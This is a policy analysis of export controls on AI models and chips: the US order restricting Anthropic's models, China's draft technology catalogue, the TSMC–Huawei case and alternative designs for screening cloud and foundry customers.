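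There is also an answer to the cloud opinions. They dealt with customers who process their own data, whereas a model that writes working attack code gives the user something new. Mayer Brown mentions a narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS was trying to control this kind of output and not AI models in general. On that reading, the order fits the older opinions much better.

But this argument would justify controlling only particular answers, and the order stopped all of them. A Canadian who uses Fable 5 to summarise a lease receives nothing of military value. Anthropic had classifiers that could at least try to separate such requests from militarily useful ones, and the government eventually accepted an improved classifier as the solution.

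Anthropic also disputes that the bypass was dangerous. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. All the models it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If these results are right, a Chinese intelligence service would have gained little from the bypass. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and weaker models' success on easy targets does not prove that the bypass would have failed on hard ones. Officials had to decide before anyone had done this testing.

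On balance, the government had good reason to act quickly, but the action it took had a weak basis in export law. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute that sets out a transparent procedure for doing so. Mayer Brown suggests a milder alternative within existing law, in which BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category for items that have no permanent classification, to publish the technical characteristics that worry it. Every developer would then know whether its models were covered.

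### The Legion lawsuit

*Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a court challenge by one of Anthropic's customers. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

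Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government, claiming a contractual right to use Fable 5. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

The case shows how a nationality rule can affect a lawful business. Legion knew who its developers were and what they were using the model for, but that did not help. If Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality, Legion's American staff could have kept working, but the Canadians would still have needed a licence.

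The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, unless the plaintiff shows that the government is likely to issue a similar one. The suit does not appear to have produced a ruling on whether API use is an export. Anthropic, which was in the best position to bring that question to court, chose to negotiate, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may get faster results that way. That advice is sensible for each company, but it lets the government use a doubtful power repeatedly without a judge examining it.

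BIS avoided the issue in its November rule on remote access by attaching the licence requirement to the chips. This approach would not work for a model provider whose servers are in the United States, because neither the chips nor the weights go abroad.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

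A registration duty took effect immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company must register before it exports any of the listed technologies, and the duty also covers exports begun but not finished by 16 October. It must register if it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, or comes under the ownership or control of a foreign party. The ministry can require registration in other cases through a notice similar to a BIS is-informed letter. When registering, the company must state the recipient, the country, the technology, its intended use and the value of the deal.

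荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, sets out the tests for large models. The draft would restrict the core technology of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The threshold for operations is the same as in the American rule of 2025, but the parameter test covers models that the American rule would not have covered. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. It would still meet the Chinese test because of its total parameter count.

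A developer can count its own model's parameters, but the model's rank depends on other companies. A model could become restricted because a competitor withdrew, or stop being restricted because ten better models came out. Rankings also differ between benchmarks, so this test is likely to cause more arguments than the other two.

The draft would also control models by their training data. It would ban exports of models that provide services after training on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on its "important data", categories from Chinese data-security law. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, adds that this applies to models of any size. The draft would also restrict exports of the most capable AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, and ban exports of agents built specially or mainly for defence, critical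 infrastructure or core government work.

That test is easier for a company to apply than most American end-use rules. A developer knows whether it has built an agent for the Chinese navy, whereas an American exporter must work out what a foreign customer will do later. The ownership rule is also easier to apply, because a Chinese company must register when a foreigner is about to take control of it, and it will almost certainly know when that is happening.

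The ownership rule is probably partly a response to the case of Manus, an AI agent that Chinese developers launched in 2025. The company behind it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. 荣 sees the new list as a way to make sure that companies know in advance which technologies they cannot sell like this.

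China's commerce ministry took the opposite position to Lutnick on API use. 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript of answers by the ministry's spokesperson, explains that the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Foreign customers can therefore keep using a restricted model through an API, an app or online software without an export licence. Installing the model on a foreign customer's own machines does count as an export, and a mistake there is permanent. If the Chinese developer instead installs it on its own cloud abroad, where the risk is easier to control, it can get an automatic licence.

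The Chinese system also relies on companies' judgment, because exporters must decide for themselves whether they have to register. But they mostly have to judge their own product and contract. The spokesperson said the revision was not aimed at any particular country or entity. A Chinese developer can therefore know that the control applies without finding out whether a Singapore company has a secret parent. The developer reports the recipient and the stated use, and officials can investigate if they want to.

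The early results are encouraging for companies, although they come from a source close to the government. 玉渊谭天 reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported the news abroad three days later. Six days is very fast for an export procedure. But these are two of China's best-known AI companies, and their experience does not show how officials would treat an obscure company with a more worrying customer. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天 they were still waiting for clearer operating instructions.

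| | US control on weights, 2025 | Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | China's draft list, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Exports of closed weights trained with over 10^26 operations | Access to two models by any foreign national | Transfers and licensing of listed technology abroad |
| Use through an API | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Published weights | Exempt | Not at issue | Exempt once published, with automatic licences for new releases |
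| What the company must establish | Training computation and the recipient's headquarters | Each user's nationality | The model's size, rank and training data, and the recipient |
| Practical effect | None, because BIS never enforced it | Both models offline for up to 18 days | Registration from 16 October |

### Open weights

Both governments allowed developers to publish weights, which anyone can then download. The EAR generally does not cover published information, and 4E091 likewise excluded published weights. China's announcement excludes technology already in the public domain. For new releases, 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that developers can get automatic licences.

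Because of these exemptions, an American developer would have needed a licence under the 2025 rule to send closed weights to one Brazilian bank, but not to post the same weights on a public website, where the bank and every military intelligence service could download them. Baidu would face much the same choice with ERNIE 5.0. According to 荣, ERNIE 5.0, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max all have more than 2 trillion parameters, but the control covers ERNIE 5.0 because it is closed, while the open versions of the other two are exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the world's top ten, is also exempt because DeepSeek has published the full weights.

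The exemption for weights that are already public is easy to defend, since a licence requirement cannot take back what people have downloaded. The treatment of new releases is harder to defend on security grounds, because a model that is too dangerous for one unvetted customer is presumably too dangerous for all of them. China's procedure at least gives officials notice before a release, which the American exemption did not. However, the spokesperson said automatic licences let exports go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them, so officials may have little time to act on the notice.

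A government may accept this risk because openness has benefits. 玉渊谭天 argues that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer, so many more institutions can check a model if they have its weights. They can also reproduce safety problems reported by others and build tools to deal with them. This is a good argument for research access, but someone with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards without the developer seeing it.

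A developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available to everyone, so it cannot screen users by identity, ownership or purpose. It can only judge whether the model is safe enough for the most dangerous person who might download it, and that judgment depends on tests of the model.

Open weights also limit what controls on other kinds of access can achieve. A user whom Anthropic bans can download Kimi K3, which may be a weaker model but has no account that anyone can close. Running it takes little computing power by the standards of the November 2026 rule. A model with 2 trillion weights at 8 bits each needs 2 terabytes of memory, and a B200 chip has about 190 gigabytes, so 16 chips would hold the model with memory left over. Together they have about 576,000 TPP, less than 5% of the threshold in § 744.24. A Chinese company could rent them in Norway without the provider needing a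 licence under that section.

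## Rules that divide the judgment between government and provider

Someone has to decide who gets access to closed models and large blocks of chips, and a government can share that decision with the seller. Officials can vet some customers in advance, ask the seller only for facts it can measure, and require a licence for everyone else. The United States has tried this most fully in chip manufacturing, after chips made in Taiwan were found in a Huawei product.

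### How TSMC's chips ended up in a Huawei processor

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest manufacturer of chips designed by other companies, stopped all shipments to Huawei in mid-September 2020, according to Taiwan News. Four years later, TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC die (a single piece of silicon) inside. The Japan Times (2025) reported that two people told Reuters the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Huawei is suspected of passing its designs to TSMC through Sophgo, according to TechSpot. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

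Sophgo was not on the Entity List when TSMC took its orders, so searching the list for its name would have found nothing. After the discovery, TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI-capable chips of seven nanometres or below to China, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

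Reuters' sources expected a fine of $1 billion or more, which would imply sales of at least $500 million, because the maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions. PhoneArena's *Huawei's chip workaround could cost Apple's chipmaker over $1 billion* puts the number of matching chips at nearly three million, though a consumer-electronics site is a weak source for such a figure. TSMC said it had always complied with the rules and was cooperating. As of April 2025, the department had taken no formal action against it.

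TSMC also argued that it could not have known much about the final user, writing in its annual report that its role in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" (Bloomberg Law, *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips*, 2025). This argument is partly convincing. A foundry holds the customer's design, which should reveal more than a cloud provider can learn from electricity use. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) accepted that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse the design file, that performance is hard to judge from the file, and that another company often packages the finished chip.

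### The presumption and three ways round it

Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat a product as a red flag if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI processors use. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal performance limit. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company build it into a more powerful product. For example, if a manufacturing process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres has 27 billion. If a packaging company puts two of these dies in one package, the product has 54 billion transistors, but the foundry has seen only the individual dies.

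The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 starts from a presumption. It covers logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one. BIS presumes that any such chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres, whatever the customer says about it. The foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption in any of three ways:

1. The chip's designer is "approved" or "authorised". BIS and other departments vet approved designers and publish their names. The first list had 33, including Apple, Nvidia and Tesla. An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, has no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and lets the foundry report on it to BIS. After 13 April 2026 it also had to apply for approval, and its authorised status would end 180 days after it applied.
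2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
3. An approved packaging company does the work and attests to the same limits. BIS initially approved 24 of these companies.

If none of these applies, the foundry must follow all the licence rules for AI chips, even if the chip is for a television.

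BIS asked each party for something it could find out. Officials, who had access to licensing records and intelligence, judged whether a designer was trustworthy. The foundry knew which process it had used, and whoever packaged the chip could count the transistors. Under these rules, Sophgo could not have qualified as an approved or authorised designer because it was a Chinese company, and a processor of the Ascend's class would very probably have exceeded 30 billion transistors. TSMC would then have needed a licence even if it did not know that Huawei was involved.

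BIS expects a foundry to keep checking designers on the approved list, so the list does not fully protect the foundry. For authorised designers, the foundry must also complete a vetting form and report to BIS every quarter on what it sold them. An unresolved "yes" on the form counts as a red flag. BIS gave this job to foundries because only a few can make such chips, and those few can report on a much larger number of designers. BIS expected 375 extra licence applications a year.

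### What the industry objected to

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, mostly accepted the structure and asked for exemptions. It wanted BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, since they are unlikely to be used to train AI models. Four dies with 9 billion transistors each could still be combined into a package with 36 billion, but the association offered to exclude chips with HBM or with connections for joining dies from the exemption. With that condition, the exemption seems reasonable.

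The association also asked BIS to exempt a foundry's own test chips and "multi-project wafers", which let several designers share the cost of making prototypes. If BIS still wanted a limit, the association suggested 600 dies or ten wafers per user in each production run, which would hardly be enough for a customer to build a data centre.

The order of events was a more awkward problem. A foundry needed the packaging company's attestation before it shipped the silicon, but the packaging company could not examine the finished product until it had received and packaged that silicon. It could therefore attest only to a plan. This weakens the count as evidence, because a dishonest customer could change the plan later.

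CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, by Barath Harithas and the former TSMC lawyer Fang-Wei Lin, points out that the rule reached further than the industry had expected. An ordinary chip well below the performance limit could need a licence simply because nobody with the right status would vouch for it. The paper also expresses doubt that BIS can enforce such complex provisions. It recommends that Chinese designers take the third route, using an approved packaging company outside China.

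### The narrowing of November 2026

BIS closed that route 22 months after opening it. The rule that created § 744.24 also removed the second and third routes for many designers. Korea's Electronic Times (2026) reports that neither is now open to designers located in, or with an ultimate parent headquartered in, China, Russia or another country of concern, or Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The paper describes the target as Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia that divide an AI chip into parts below the transistor limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. It adds that small and medium-sized designers had been the main users of these routes.

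TSMC reacted within days. The Business Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, describes instructions to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. Chinese designers can generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips don't need HBM or advanced packaging. Previously, TSMC could decide whether a chip fell outside the controls by checking its computing power and other technical characteristics. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, warned that the change threatens chips for smartphones, televisions and cars.

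A low transistor count no longer helps a designer in one of these countries, even though a television chip with 3 billion transistors is no more useful for training AI than it was in October. BIS wanted oversight of the customer as well as the chip, and it has probably made evasion harder, but lawful designers now have to wait for licences. The change also makes foundries rely more on judging who their customers are, which they are bad at because a Taiwanese designer with a hidden Chinese parent looks just like one without.

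### One customer under different rules

One case shows how other designs divide the work. Suppose a Singapore company that is on no list asks to rent 2,000 B200 chips in Norway from an American cloud provider for four months. Its only shareholder is a British Virgin Islands holding company that will not name its owners, who could be a family investment fund or a Chinese AI developer. The rental comes to about 72 million TPP, six times the threshold in § 744.24.

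Under a pure list, the company gets its chips regardless of who owns it. The suspended Affiliates Rule would change that only if an owner was on the list. Under a pure catch-all, the result depends on which provider the company asks. The table sets out the alternatives.

| Design | Who decides | Main evidence | Who pays for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption with exceptions | Government vets parties, seller measures | Official vetting and technical facts | Lawful customers who must wait for a licence |
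| List of approved buyers | Government | Application, records and site visits | Lawful buyers not yet approved |
| Safe harbour | Seller, after set checks | Documents the checks require | The public, if a front passes |
| Advance ruling | Government | Seller's file and intelligence | The public if officials clear a front, the customer if they are slow |
| Shared intelligence | Seller | Its own file and official warnings | The seller, and customers named wrongly |
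| Reporting duty | Government, after a report | Seller's report | The public, until officials act |

A presumption like the one for foundries would block the Singapore company's order until the company proved where its ultimate parent was based or the provider got a licence. That would keep out the Chinese developer, but also the family fund if it would rather give up the chips than reveal its owners. The original foundry rule reduced this problem with a technical test that an innocent customer could pass without revealing its owners. Cloud providers have no good equivalent. They can count chips, but this order is far too large to be presumed harmless, and they can't tell from its size who placed it.

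### Lists of approved buyers

Since 2007 BIS has kept a list of "validated end users", foreign buyers approved to receive specified items without a separate licence for each shipment. The foundry rule uses the same interagency process to approve designers and packaging companies. Officials consider an applicant's record, its ability to prevent diversion, its relationships with other companies and whether they need to inspect its premises. An approved company must report material changes promptly, so officials should learn if it gets a new owner.

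The Singapore company would have to name its owners to apply. If it refused, it would stay off the list and need an ordinary licence. BIS could also approve the cloud provider and leave it to vet its own customers, but then the provider would have to judge the same holding company with no more evidence than before.

Approval places demands on companies, and the government can withdraw it. The 2025 AI Diffusion rule included a version for data centres that never came into operation. CSIS advised data centres considering it to weigh the compliance work, their business ties with China and their willingness to disclose trade secrets to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed companies from the validated end-user programme in December 2024, in rules it published alongside its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced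 Computing* (2024). In August 2025 it announced that Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China would lose the status, which had let them import American chipmaking tools. It later gave them annual licences instead. Using a list of approved buyers can be quick. In June 2026 the government exempted Anthropic's trusted partners within two weeks of its order. Such a list works well for a few large, stable companies, but it is much less useful for a company that officials have never heard of.

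### Safe harbours

A safe harbour would protect a seller that completes a fixed set of checks, even if the customer turns out to be a front. US export law has no general safe harbour for judging customers. BIS proposed one in 2004 but dropped it. The nearest working example is the transistor count in the foundry rule, which is used to clear chips rather than customers.

Whether the Singapore company passes depends on how the checks treat missing information. If the provider only has to collect a company registration, an ownership chart and a signed statement, the company passes no matter who owns it. If the provider must verify every owner by name, the company must reveal its owners or go without the chips. A determined Chinese developer could still get the chips by putting forward someone else as the nominal owner, and the provider would have met its obligations.

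A checklist also gives staff less reason to act on a clue that isn't on it. The rule could remedy this by making completed checks a defence against the claim that the provider should have seen a "high probability", but not against proof that it actually knew. A provider whose engineer recognised the customer's staff from a Chinese laboratory would then still have to stop. This would protect honest providers without helping deliberate wrongdoers much.

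### Asking the government first

A seller that can't resolve a red flag can already ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. An advance ruling would go further by giving the seller a binding answer about a named customer within a fixed time. For the Singapore company, the provider would send in its file and officials would compare it with what they knew. They could refuse approval until the holding company named its owners. A single provider often can't insist on this without losing the customer to a less strict competitor.

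Advice on the general law may not last, as providers who relied on the 2009 cloud opinion found in November 2026. A ruling on one customer could be firmer because it would cover a particular contract and set of owners, though it would lapse if those facts changed. BIS would need enough staff to answer quickly, and a high size threshold would help by limiting the number of requests.

Officials could instead share what they know and leave the decision to the seller. Banking offers a precedent. The Treasury's financial-crime office can send banks the names of suspects, and the banks must search their records and report any matches. The law also protects banks from lawsuits when they share suspicions about money laundering with each other.

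The two providers described earlier can be used to estimate how much such warnings help. One put the chance that a customer was a front at 17%, and the other put it at 57%. Suppose officials hold damaging information on 60% of fronts and, wrongly, on 1% of honest companies.

| | Before asking | Officials have a warning | Officials have nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First provider | 17% | 93% | 8% |
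| Second provider | 57% | 99% | 35% |

A warning settles the matter for both providers, but without one the second provider still sees about a one-in-three chance of a front. Officials may also hold back a warning to protect a source, so the lack of a warning would be weaker evidence than the table suggests. A company that officials wrongly suspect could lose several providers at once without learning why, which is a good reason to pair any sharing scheme with a way to appeal.

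### Reporting and then waiting

Under a reporting duty, the provider passes on what it knows and officials decide whether to intervene. This suits the Singapore case in one respect, because any provider can accurately report that the customer will not name its owners. But the report may come too late. On the schedule BIS set for foundries, a sale at the start of a quarter might not appear in a report until four months later. With 2,000 B200s and DeepSeek's efficiency, the customer could train a model like V3 in about 26 days and leave before the first report was due.

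Merger law handles a similar problem by making companies report large deals and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing them. If the government does nothing, they can go ahead. At the assumed $3 per chip per hour, a 30-day wait for the Singapore company would cost the provider about $4.3 million in rent if the chips stood idle, though it could rent them to someone else for the month. For large customers with undisclosed owners, a waiting period seems better than a report after the fact. Officials would have to act on their information before the customer could use the chips, and the provider would not have to guess what that information was.

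### Bright lines, seller responsibility and private policing

Companies generally prefer rules they can apply without guessing. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked for "straightforward compliance obligations" and quick answers to technical questions, and BIS presented the foundry rule as a set of objective, bright-line tests. After the November 2026 rule, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call in Malaysia for clearer guidance and support for companies. However, precise rules have not given the chip industry much stability. Within about three years the key transistor figure fell from 50 billion to 30 billion, and then stopped mattering for many designers. A clear rule can also cover a great deal of harmless trade.

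Some security analysts, such as Egan and Heim in their 2023 proposal, want cloud providers to take more responsibility for identifying restricted users. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that BIS first needs clear statutory authority over rented computing power, and that the Senate bill defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The case for provider responsibility is that providers have evidence about their customers that officials lack, because officials cannot watch every contract. A provider also has little reason to look for customers that front for restricted users if it risks nothing by accepting them.

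That argument is strongest if officials also help sellers judge well. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that penalties are rising while government-led training and outreach have slowed. A seller that faces larger fines with less guidance will probably refuse more doubtful customers, many of whom will be lawful. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes resistance to the remote-access bill from industry groups and from foreign governments wary of such sweeping authority over a cross-border service. It expects the viability of cloud controls to depend partly on their scope and on how robust their technical enforcement is.

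Civil-liberties groups worry about private companies doing police work. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Global Network Initiative raised privacy objections to the 2024 customer-identification proposal. Private screening can also avoid some limits on the state, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the US government but not those a company makes for its own reasons. If the law requires the search, however, a court may treat the company as the government's agent.

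American law on child sexual abuse material avoids much of this problem by requiring online services to report what they find without requiring them to search for it. A similar rule for model providers would require them to report a missile project that staff happened to notice, but not to read everyone's requests. However, the providers that looked least would file fewer reports. Most foreign customers abroad would gain little from the constitutional argument, because the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect them.

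The objection is much weaker for the Singapore company. Asking who owns a business that wants 2,000 chips is far less intrusive than reading an individual's conversations with a model, and banks already ask this before they lend. The main privacy risk is what happens to the owners' names afterwards, so a rule could require the provider to delete them after a fixed period and limit which agencies may see them.
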